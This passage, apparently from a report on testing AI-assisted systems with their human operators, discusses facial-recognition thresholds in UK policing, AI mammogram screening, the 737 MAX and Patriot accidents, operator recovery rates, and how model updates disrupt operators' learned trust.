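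Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches, but at that setting the software found 98 per cent of Asian people, 91 per cent of white people and only 87 per cent of Black people. The lower rate for Black people makes crimes by people in that group harder to solve, which harms the victims. Of the settings in the table, 0.85 looks like the best compromise for the laboratory's photographs, with few errors of either kind. Those photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, and the laboratory notes that a threshold may need adjusting for images of different quality.

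### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police leaders acted on these findings more than a year before the public saw them. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey trace the events using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed this decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

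The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 such searches to 3,500. According to the council's documents, the change reduced bias by race, age and sex but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

Whether the forces were right depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. The 56 and 14 per cent figures don't distinguish correct matches from false ones. In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 removed nearly all the false matches and only about 2 per cent of the correct ones. If the same was true of police images, the higher threshold mostly spared officers from investigating the wrong people. But a blurred still from a security camera may score poorly even against the right person's photograph, in which case police also lost good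 leads. The council could have checked by running a few hundred searches at both thresholds and following up the candidates. Without such a count, forces could see which leads they had lost but couldn't tell how many wrong candidates the higher threshold had removed.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the system now uses. The Home Office says in its *Summary* that at the operational setting the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person is in the database. That rate is consistent with the laboratory's results at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. False matches rise from 2.7 per cent of searches at 0.80 to almost a third at 0.70, so the public can't tell how serious the problem is in practice.

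The ICO learned of the bias only in the last week of November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, even though it was in regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### What operators were told and what they did

The Home Office published the tests on 4 December 2025. Its *Summary* describes the existing procedure, which is mainly a second check. A trained operator compares the candidates with the probe image and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again. Officers must treat the match as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other evidence before they act.

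In response to the findings, police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of these checks. The *Summary* mentions no new rule for the searches where false matches are most common. An operator could therefore have received the reminder without learning that a candidate match for a young Black woman needs more scrutiny than one for an older white man.

The Home Office also bought a new algorithm, which it says "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". As with the Met's live system, that finding holds only at particular settings, so the new algorithm will need a threshold rule too. The Home Office planned to test it in operation in early 2026. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the database ran version 5.5 of the old software when the supplier had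 reached 5.9, and the supplier said that later versions had much less bias.

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces were using the system. The inspectorate's November 2026 report shows that officers did not always follow the procedure. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and required further enquiries. Some acted without enough supporting evidence, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Operators also submitted blurred images and images with several faces, which a rule on permitted conditions could have excluded.

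The inspectors also found that police did not always record their use of the system, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software. Without a record, a supervisor can't tell whether anyone carried out the checks.

Officers also have to check the results of a growing number of searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the same inspectorate urged forces to adopt a rule that no investigation should close before officers had searched the database for any suitable images. CaraComp reports that the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. That left officers with about 216,000 searches to review. The 74 per cent figure may not cover exactly the same systems as the earlier 56 per cent, but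 it is hard to reconcile with the strict threshold of 2024, which returned matches in only 14 per cent of searches.

No published study measures how well the second check works. The laboratory tested only the software and deliberately left out the operators' review. The inspectors found lapses but did not establish what share of wrong candidates officers catch. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. POST notes that two months later the technology played a part in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man.

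The government now plans to put the rules into law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' report, proposes specific powers and duties for police and a new oversight body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body could ask for a published threshold and a count of the correct and incorrect matches above and below it, both of which were missing in 2024.

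### A change of workflow in breast screening

Radiologists in southern Sweden tested a new procedure more thoroughly. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, which takes a lot of scarce staff time. An AI system can give each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, so a clinic could have fewer people read the examinations that score below a chosen threshold.

Lång, Dustler and colleagues tried this on local records in *Identifying Normal Mammograms in a Large Screening Population Using Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2021. They ran the system on 9,581 past examinations from Malmö, in which radiologists had found 68 cancers. If radiologists had skipped the examinations that scored 1 or 2, they would have had 19 per cent fewer to read and missed none of those cancers. Skipping all those that scored 5 or lower would have cut the workload by 53 per cent but missed 7 of the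 68 cancers. With so few cancers in the sample, the result at the lower threshold is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 4 per cent.

A later randomised trial in the region kept a radiologist on every examination. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also see the score and the areas that the software had marked as suspicious. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported the first results in 2023, in *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Screen Reading versus Standard Double Reading*:

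| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists made about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1, which suggests that staff followed the new procedure. Their workload fell by 44 per cent, and they found no fewer cancers. The apparent gain in cancers found could be due to chance, and the trial can't separate the effect of the threshold from that of the marks on the images. But it compared the whole procedure with the one it would replace, and it counted both kinds of error. British police could run a similar trial by randomly assigning searches to two thresholds and counting the suspects correctly identified and the innocent people investigated under each.

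## Relying on training to cover a known weakness

A unit that tells its analysts to search foggy video by eye has also accepted a detector that misses about one vehicle in three in dense fog, because it expects the analysts to make up for the flaw. Programme officials can justify fielding almost any flawed system in the same way, by saying that training will take care of the problem the testers found.

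That argument depends on four premises:

1. Someone has described the flaw to the operators.
2. The operators can recognise it in time to act.
3. They will respond correctly under the workload of a real shift.
4. Testers have checked all this with ordinary operators and the real system.

Analysts can be counted on to recover a missed vehicle only if the first three premises all hold. Suppose 90 per cent of analysts have learned about the fog problem, 90 per cent of those notice when the video is foggy enough to matter, and 90 per cent of those then find the vehicle by eye. Analysts would then recover about 73 per cent of the misses (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To recover 80 per cent, each figure would have to be about 93 per cent. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because an analyst who never heard about the problem may still spot the vehicle, but the unit will not know the rate until someone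 tests it.

### How much depends on the operators

In the mixed-weather test, the detector missed 6 per cent of vehicles. The share that nobody reports depends on how many of those misses the analysts recover:

vehicles still missed = detector's miss rate × (1 − recovery rate)

The detector misses 6 per cent of vehicles. If analysts recover 80 per cent of those misses, 1.2 per cent of vehicles go unreported. If they recover only 30 per cent, 4.2 per cent go unreported, which is three and a half times as many with the same software and the same test report. To get down to 1.2 per cent with analysts who recover only 30 per cent, the developer would have to cut the detector's miss rate to about 1.7 per cent.

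An average recovery rate can mislead, because fog hides vehicles from people as well as from software. Of the 60 misses in 1,000 scenes, 27 were in clear weather and 33 in fog. If analysts recover 80 per cent of the misses in clear weather but only 30 per cent of those in fog, about 28 vehicles remain undetected. A tester who measured recovery only in clear weather would predict 12.

People can also reject correct output. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, the record of a session at an international summit in Seoul, note that testers often overlook this possibility. If analysts dismiss 2 per cent of the detector's 940 correct flags, they add about 19 missed vehicles to the 12 that remain after good recovery. If they dismiss more than about 5 per cent, they lose more vehicles than they recover, although they may also be catching false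 alarms.

More reliable software does not always make a better system, because the result also depends on how well people can correct its errors. Helmer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is 95 per cent reliable but whose errors people struggle to correct. It may do worse in practice than one that is 90 per cent reliable and easier to work with. If people correct 20 per cent of the first system's errors and 70 per cent of the second's, the final error rates are 4 per cent and 3 per cent.

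### Fixing the system instead

Safety engineers object that removing a hazard is more dependable than training people to avoid it. A repaired detector would find vehicles in fog on every shift, but training works only if each new analyst learns the lesson and still applies it at the end of a long night. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the work of ten aviation authorities and NASA, likewise argues in its covering letter that designers should eliminate or reduce hazards in the aircraft itself and depend as little as possible on pilots' actions.

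The review describes a simple instruction that failed. After a Helios Airways accident in 2005, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required Boeing 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a horn warned of low cabin pressure. The horn later sounded on an American airliner while an FAA inspector was on board, and the crew did not put on their masks. The FAA also kept receiving reports of crews who reacted wrongly to the horn, and in 2008 it added a compulsory briefing before the first flight of each day.

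Supporters of fielding reply that some flaws take a long time to remove. The developer may need a whole winter to collect enough foggy video, and the retrained model may then fail somewhere new. Meanwhile, a unit without the detector also overlooks vehicles. If its analysts miss 8 per cent by eye, the detector helps even if poor training leaves 4.2 per cent of vehicles unreported. If they miss only 3 per cent, the unit is better off without it until the training improves.

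The reply is weaker when a partial fix is available. The developer might be unable to make the detector work in fog but could add an on-screen warning that appears when visibility drops. Analysts would no longer have to judge whether the fog was dense enough to matter. The unit could also switch the detector off in dense fog, so that nobody mistakes an unflagged road for a clear one.

Some flaws are also hard to fix only because testers found them late. Hawley, an engineering psychologist, has more than 35 years of experience with the US Army's Patriot air defence system. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that most serious evaluation of military systems waits until development is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to redesign anything. Training may then be the only remedy that still fits the schedule. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing similarly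 calls for early tests of trust and human-machine teaming to avoid costly rework.

Two sets of accidents show how the premises can fail. Both involved conventional automation, not machine learning, so they are better evidence about the people and organisations around a flawed system than about AI. They also cannot show how often training fails, because investigators rarely write reports about flaws that well-trained operators handled without harm.

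### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than the previous model's and tended to push the nose further up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, a high reading from one of two sensors was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could counter the movement with switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

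On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigation agency, lists four assumptions that Boeing made about the pilots:

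- They would readily recognise the movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would handle a failure like this one. Boeing made that assumption and therefore rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". These ratings determine how strict the requirements are for design, procedures and training, so the assumption also weakened the case for a safer design and for teaching pilots about the failure.

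Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate the sensor fault that might cause the movement. In real flight, the fault also shook the captain's control column and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the test pilots, who had one clear problem to solve, the airline crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered most. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses.

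Three crews faced the fault, and each responded differently. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the pilots noticed that it kept trimming itself nose-down and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. They turned the switches back on, saw the problem return, turned them off again and flew on by hand. The crew on the next flight countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Flight data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

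Pilots had received different information before each of the two crashes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the draft manual for flight crews described MCAS, but that the description was removed in early 2016. At about the same time, Boeing was revising the software to act at low speeds. No formal process ensured that specialists in operations, human factors and other fields agreed to the removal. As a result, the FAA board that assessed training needs was not fully aware of MCAS and could not judge what pilots needed to learn about it.

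After the first crash, the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure that described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The second crash happened four months later. The written procedure could not give pilots practice in recovering from the flaw. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the simulator course included a runaway stabiliser but did not specifically teach pilots how speed affects the force needed to trim by hand, or how to recover an aircraft already badly out of trim.

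Both reviews relied on preliminary accident reports, and training was only one of several possible factors, but both say the accident crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A different design could also have avoided part of the problem. Readings from the aircraft's two sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so software that compared them could have detected the fault.

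The drone analyst has a different recognition problem from the pilots, who received too many warnings at once. A missed vehicle produces no warning, so the analyst has to recognise the fog and search the video before there is any sign that something has gone wrong.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them as aircraft or as various kinds of missile. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine of them against Iraqi ballistic missiles. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

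*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that the Patriot software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the Army did not incorporate the finding into operator training, tactics or standing procedures. It assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but had not tested whether they could.

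Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Army's inquiry criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. When the software mistook a Tornado for a missile homing in on the Patriot's radar, the Patriot crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Hawley warns against putting too much blame on the operators, who largely did what they had been trained to do.

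Earlier tests had also revealed problems in how people worked with Patriot. Officials commonly dismissed these as isolated training issues that units or schools could fix later. This let the programme close findings without acting on them, and most of the problems were never addressed.

A separate review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating rules were largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. Those rules suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft also performed very poorly, as many training exercises had already shown.

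With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition flights. A crew was unlikely to learn about such a rare error from its own experience, so someone had to tell crews what the tests had found.

The second shooting also shows how a hurried safeguard can fail. Hawley explains that after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing, but the software stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The first available launcher fired automatically, and its missile hit the F/A-18. The officer either did not know the order would have this effect or forgot under pressure.

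Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his account supports a view he already held. The Defense Science Board's findings match much of his account. The board wanted operators to have more control over the system, which would require changing the software and displays in addition to training operators.

Patriot's record also supports the case for fielding flawed systems. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. After the second shooting, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Hawley notes that this effectively removed the system from combat, because a missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. The restriction did no harm only because, by luck, no more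 missiles came. Hawley also accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm human operators and make a high degree of automation necessary.

### Testing operators and the system together

Helmer and colleagues observe that many military systems depend on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check effectively whether the person will do so. Testers can measure the detector's 6 per cent miss rate by testing it alone, but to measure the recovery rate they have to test it with trained analysts using it.

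The participants should be ordinary analysts who have taken the same course that units will receive, with the same kind of instructor and the same number of hours. They should use the real statement of limits and procedures. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020), cybersecurity tests may similarly include operators, training, support documents and tactics as well as equipment. For some autonomous weapons, officials must also verify before fielding that the training has been shown to work.

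Natural failures are too rare for a short test, because an analyst would have to see about 170 vehicles to encounter ten that the detector missed. Testers can plant failures by replaying recorded video in which they know the detector missed something. This keeps the fog, the poor contrast and anything else that accompanied the miss. Removing the detector's flag from clear video would repeat Boeing's mistake of testing a failure without the conditions that would accompany it.

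Planted failures should still be uncommon in a test of the recovery rate, because the test has to measure what analysts do when the detector is usually right. If the detector fails in half the clips, analysts will soon suspect all its output and recover more misses than they would on a normal shift. A training exam can use that many failures because it tests whether a trainee can tell good output from bad.

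Some of the failures should be ones the course did not cover, such as vehicles hidden in dust. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, quote the Defense Science Board's call for Patriot training with "unbriefed surprises". They add that repeating the incidents of 2003 would not be enough, because future failures will differ. Later experience supports them. The Army added similar incidents to its Patriot course and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that such incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations their training had not covered.

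The workload also has to be realistic, including the boredom. The general who commissioned the Army's study of Patriot crews described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A one-hour test with constant activity would not show how operators perform after a long quiet period. For the drone analyst, a better test would last a full shift, with several video feeds, radio messages and long stretches of empty road. Some of the planted misses should come near the end.

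### Comparison groups and sample size

Testers also need comparison groups to tell what the training contributed. They could randomly assign analysts to work without the detector, with the detector and the written statement of limits, or with the detector and the full course. Suppose these groups leave 5 per cent, 4.2 per cent and 1.2 per cent of vehicles unreported. The detector would then bring little benefit without the course. Without the middle group, testers might have credited the software with the whole improvement.

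The number of available participants limits the size of such a test. Developers can run a model on thousands of cases, but Helmer and colleagues estimate that testers can get tens of participants at best for most systems. A small test can still be useful if each person faces several failures. Suppose 20 analysts each face ten planted misses, split between clear weather and fog in about the same proportions as in the original test, and recover 160 of the 200.

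The 200 trials are not independent, because some analysts are more careful than others and will do better on most of their trials. If analysts' recovery rates typically differ from the average by about 20 percentage points, the 95 per cent interval for the average runs from about 71 to 89 per cent. At those rates, between 0.6 and 1.8 per cent of all vehicles would go unreported. This estimate is precise enough to rule out a recovery rate of 30 per cent, but not to detect a small difference between two versions of the course.

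### What to measure

Paragraph 3.3.a(3) of the Department of Defense manual on operational testing of AI lists eight aspects of human-machine integration that testers must evaluate. The manual does not specify how to measure each one for a particular system. For the detector, testers could use the following:

| What the manual lists | A measurement for the detector |
|---|---|
| The tasks of the system, including its human operator, and what might prevent success | Each step from flag to report, and where a miss could go unnoticed |
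| Usability | How often analysts misread a flag or the detector's status |
| Accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload | Errors in the final reports, time taken to report, and the number of video feeds the team can handle |
| Whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected performance | Analysts' predictions of whether the detector will be right, in clear weather, fog and dust |
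| Confidence between the user and the system | Analysts' stated confidence in the output, compared with how often it is right |
| Whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour | The share of planted misses that analysts recover in time |
| Instructions and resources | The share of analysts who can find and apply the rule for fog |
| Overall effectiveness of the human-machine team | Vehicles left unreported with and without the detector |

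The recovery rate belongs under unexpected behaviour, even though the testers expect the failure. A miss in fog may still surprise the analyst, and the manual focuses on whether the user can prevent a bad outcome. Testers should record late recoveries separately, because finding the vehicle after the convoy has reached it does not prevent that outcome.

The list does not mention the training course by name, so a tester could evaluate the written instructions without checking whether the course had taught analysts to use them. The list also defines workload as how much work the system can handle, rather than how hard the operator has to work to keep up. Elsewhere, the manual calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators. Testers could combine these with a simpler check, such as whether the recovery rate falls when an analyst has to watch a fourth feed.

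Questionnaires can't replace these measurements. During a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley encountered testers who treated operators' performance as a secondary issue that questionnaires could mostly cover. He points out that operators unfamiliar with a new system often don't know what they are missing. An analyst who overlooked every vehicle in the fog could honestly report that the detector had worked well.

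The manual also sets no pass mark for any of the eight aspects. The unit should set one before the test, based on the share of vehicles it can accept missing. If it can accept 2 per cent and the detector misses 6 per cent, analysts must recover at least two thirds of the misses without dismissing correct flags. An average recovery rate of 80 per cent with an interval that starts at 71 would pass, but the same average from a smaller test might not, because the interval would be wider and could start below two thirds.

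### Test crews and later users

If a system misses 6 per cent of vehicles and hand-picked analysts catch 80 per cent of those misses during testing, 1.2 per cent of vehicles will go unreported in the test. If ordinary analysts catch only 50 per cent, the figure in actual use will be 3 per cent. The flaw will seem to be under control until less experienced analysts take over.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that neither Boeing's test pilots nor the FAA's evaluation pilots for the 737 MAX were representative of airline pilots. In the flights that validated the training, an experienced airline captain sat beside an experienced test pilot. Boeing also assumed that pilots would act immediately, without allowing for national differences in training. US airlines had to hire pilots with at least 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries had no such requirement for co-pilots.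 The review recommended assessing training with ordinary airline captains and co-pilots who had a range of experience.

Poorly prepared crews distort a test in the opposite direction. Before the 2006 Patriot test, the participating unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley considered this a serious threat to the results. If such a crew shoots at a friendly aircraft, testers cannot easily tell whether the new software or the poor preparation was the cause.

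Testers can reduce both distortions by recording each participant's experience, hours of instruction and exam results. They should compare these with what later users will have. If the test crew took a ten-day course from the developer's engineers and units will get three days with their own instructors, the test has not measured the training that units will rely on. Testing a second group after the three-day course would show how much less recovery the shorter course provides.

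### When the training proves inadequate

According to Hawley, the Army Evaluation Center concluded from the 2006 Patriot test that the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. The Army had developed the software to correct many of the problems seen in 2003, but friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent during the test.

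In the same year, the Army's test command found no sign that units could spare the time, people or resources to train adequately on a group of digital command systems. A longer and better course might have helped Patriot crews, but units that have no time for a course need a simpler system or permission to use only the parts they can learn.

Test results don't help if the people who approve a system never see them. Hawley reports that the request to release the new Patriot software mostly omitted the shortcomings in training and human performance that the test had shown. The Army's air defence school made progress on a better course, but the request gave the approving official little reason to wait for it.

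If analysts catch only 30 per cent of the detector's misses, the unit can improve the course and test again, add an on-screen warning for fog, or bar the detector in conditions where people cannot make up for its errors. It may also decide that the remaining miss rate of 4.2 per cent is acceptable because searching without the detector is worse. The official who approves the detector's use should work from the measured 30 per cent until a new test gives a better figure, even if the course was meant to achieve 80 per cent.

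## Keeping training and procedures current after fielding

A measured recovery rate applies to one version of the detector, used in specific conditions by analysts who took a specific course. Any of these can change after fielding. The developer may release a new version, the unit may move from desert to forest, or an analyst may report a kind of miss that no tester has seen. Each event triggers a re-test if the unit has listed it in advance and assigned someone to act on it. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests after a change but not a new course, so units have to add the course themselves.

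| Trigger | What testers re-test | What the unit rewrites | Who needs retraining | What analysts do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model changes | Both versions on the same scenes, then analysts using the new one | The statement of limits, the lesson clips and any rule based on the old errors | Everyone who used the old version, but only on what changed | Keep the old version, or follow both the old and the new precautions |
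| The conditions of use change | The detector in the new conditions | The list of tested conditions and the rule on permitted use | Analysts who will work in those conditions | Check both flags and unflagged video |
| A field report shows something new | The reported failure, on fresh clips | Whatever the new test shows to be wrong or missing | Everyone who may meet the failure | Follow a temporary precaution and report similar cases |

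### When the model changes

An update can make a system more accurate and still lead its operators to make mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes errors on them. The doctor has no reason to check those patients more carefully, and may now make the wrong decision about some of them.

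Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to what operators have learned, and measure it as the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and its successor gets 85 of the same 100 right:

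| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Compatibility is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. The update removed 13 errors and added 8. More than half of the new version's 15 errors are in cases where operators had good reason to trust the old version.

In the Marvin game, players earn 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lose 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. A player who knew exactly when the old version failed would earn 320 cents per 100 cases. With the same habits, that player would accept 72 correct answers and 8 wrong ones from the new version and earn 160 cents, 160 less than before the update. After learning the new version's failures perfectly, the player would earn 340 cents, 20 more than before the update. The player would therefore need 800 cases with perfect new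 knowledge to make up the loss from every 100 cases handled with the old habits.

Bansal and colleagues used the same game to test updates on online workers. Each worker played 150 rounds, and after round 75 Marvin's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 per cent. For one group, Marvin kept failing on the same kind of object. For a second, it failed on only part of the old set, for example on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a third, it began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Workers in the third group scored lower than workers who kept the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin. The second group's update raised scores.

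Scores eventually settled again after the disruption. Analysts seldom get the immediate feedback these workers had, so they might keep their old habits much longer.

Ordinary retraining can easily produce new errors of this kind. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000 to predict whether a convict would reoffend, a borrower would default or a hospital patient would die. Every model performed better with more data, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model got wrong 60 per cent of the cases the old model had got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these figures may overstate the usual disruption.

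Developers can limit the damage while they train the model. A model learns by reducing its loss, a number that grows with its errors, and the usual formula ignores what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on cases the old version got right

The developer chooses λ. If it is 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts double. In the researchers' tests, raising λ at first made updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy more. An organisation buying an update can ask the developer for its compatibility and accuracy figures, and for a more compatible version if it would be hard to teach operators about the new errors.

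*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to each user. In one set of tests, choosing the best variant for each user brought an average improvement of about 13 per cent, but some users gained little or nothing. A unit would also struggle to use this approach because, if every analyst had a slightly different detector, no single lesson or statement of limits would be right for all of them.

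### Comparing two versions of the detector

A compatibility score gives equal weight to every case that the old version got right and the update gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues also define a narrower kind of compatibility that counts only the cases where operators trust the system. For the vehicle detector, a new miss in clear weather is more dangerous than one in dense fog, because analysts already search the video by eye in fog.

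Suppose the developer retrains the detector on more foggy video. Testers run the new version 3 on the same 1,000 scenes that they used for version 2:

| Weather | Both versions find the vehicle | Only version 2 finds it | Only version 3 finds it | Neither finds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (900) | 846 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Dense fog (100) | 65 | 2 | 25 | 8 |

Version 3 finds 945 vehicles, compared with 940 for version 2, and its compatibility is 0.97. However, it misses 45 vehicles in clear weather, up from 27, and analysts accept an unflagged road in those conditions. Of the 29 newly missed vehicles, 27 are in clear weather. Most of the gains are in fog, where analysts don't accept an unflagged road.

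Testers can be somewhat confident in this conclusion because they ran both versions on the same scenes. The overall gain of five vehicles could easily be due to chance, but in clear weather 27 scenes got worse and 9 got better. Two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven less than once in 100 tests.

The testers next look for a pattern in the 27 scenes. Suppose 20 of them show pale vehicles on gravel. The testers film more scenes like these before they call this a weakness. They also retest for false alarms, because retraining may have changed how often they occur. If the gravel problem is real, the testers have to remeasure the share of misses that analysts recover, because the old rate came from a different kind of miss.

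In fog, version 3 found 90 of the 100 vehicles, but the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 83 to 94 per cent, so the test does not show that the detector meets the unit's standard of 90 per cent. Until the testers have more scenes, the unit therefore keeps its rule to search foggy video by eye. In general, a unit should add a precaution as soon as it has reason to suspect a new weakness, and drop an existing precaution only when a test supports the change. For a while, analysts will have to search video of both fog and gravel by eye, and the unit needs to plan time for this.

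A new version can also disrupt other software. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) warns that improving one model in a chain can make the whole chain perform worse.

Testers should retest the whole system even if the developer changed only one part of it, because other parts may depend on quirks of the old version. For example, a program that joins a detector's flags into tracks may depend on quirks of version 2 of the detector.

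### What to teach after an update

Horvitz and colleagues, whose advice grew out of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, recommend refresher training for operators at regular intervals, when a system enters a new setting, and when developers revise a model with new data, because the revised system may behave in ways operators don't expect. They cite the Marvin experiment for this last point, so their advice rests partly on a game played by online workers. They don't specify how long the refresher should be or what it should cover.

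A short course limited to what changed is the obvious format, and the comparison of the two versions supplies most of its material. For version 3, an instructor might use 24 clips:

- Ten show pale vehicles on gravel, some of which version 3 finds and some of which it misses.
- Six show vehicles in dense fog that only version 3 finds, so that analysts understand what has improved and why the old rule still applies.
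- Eight show ordinary scenes where nothing has changed, so that analysts don't start to distrust the detector everywhere.

Before seeing each result, the analyst predicts whether version 3 will find the vehicle. Analysts who keep relying on version 3 over gravel need a longer session. A written notice alone would help less because, like the FAA's expanded procedure for 737 MAX pilots, it gives no practice.

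Analysts who join after the update can skip the comparison and take the full revised course. An analyst who returns from three months' leave may have missed two updates and needs to learn everything that has changed since the version they last used. The unit therefore needs to record which version each analyst has trained on, as well as the course date.

It is unclear how well such short courses work, because the Marvin experiment measured the harm from an update and did not try to teach workers about it. A unit can check by giving the same exam to analysts who took the short course and analysts who took the full one. The exam should include many cases where the old habit gives the wrong answer.

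### When the conditions of use change

Users often find uses for equipment that its designers did not plan. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they developed techniques to do it with the same bomb. The guidebook says similar changes are likely with autonomous systems, but these have no operator in continuous control to make the adaptation work. Testers will probably have to establish whether the system works in its new use. For instance, a self-driving vehicle built for marked American roads might have to drive on the left in Britain or on roads without markings.

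Some changes in the detector's use require more work than others. If the unit moves to a similar road with less traffic, the detector's recall and false-alarm rate may stay the same, in which case testers only need to recalculate the share of flags that are correct. If one scene in 200 contains a vehicle, only about 9 flags in 100 would be correct. Analysts should be told this before their first shift, or they may conclude that the detector is broken.

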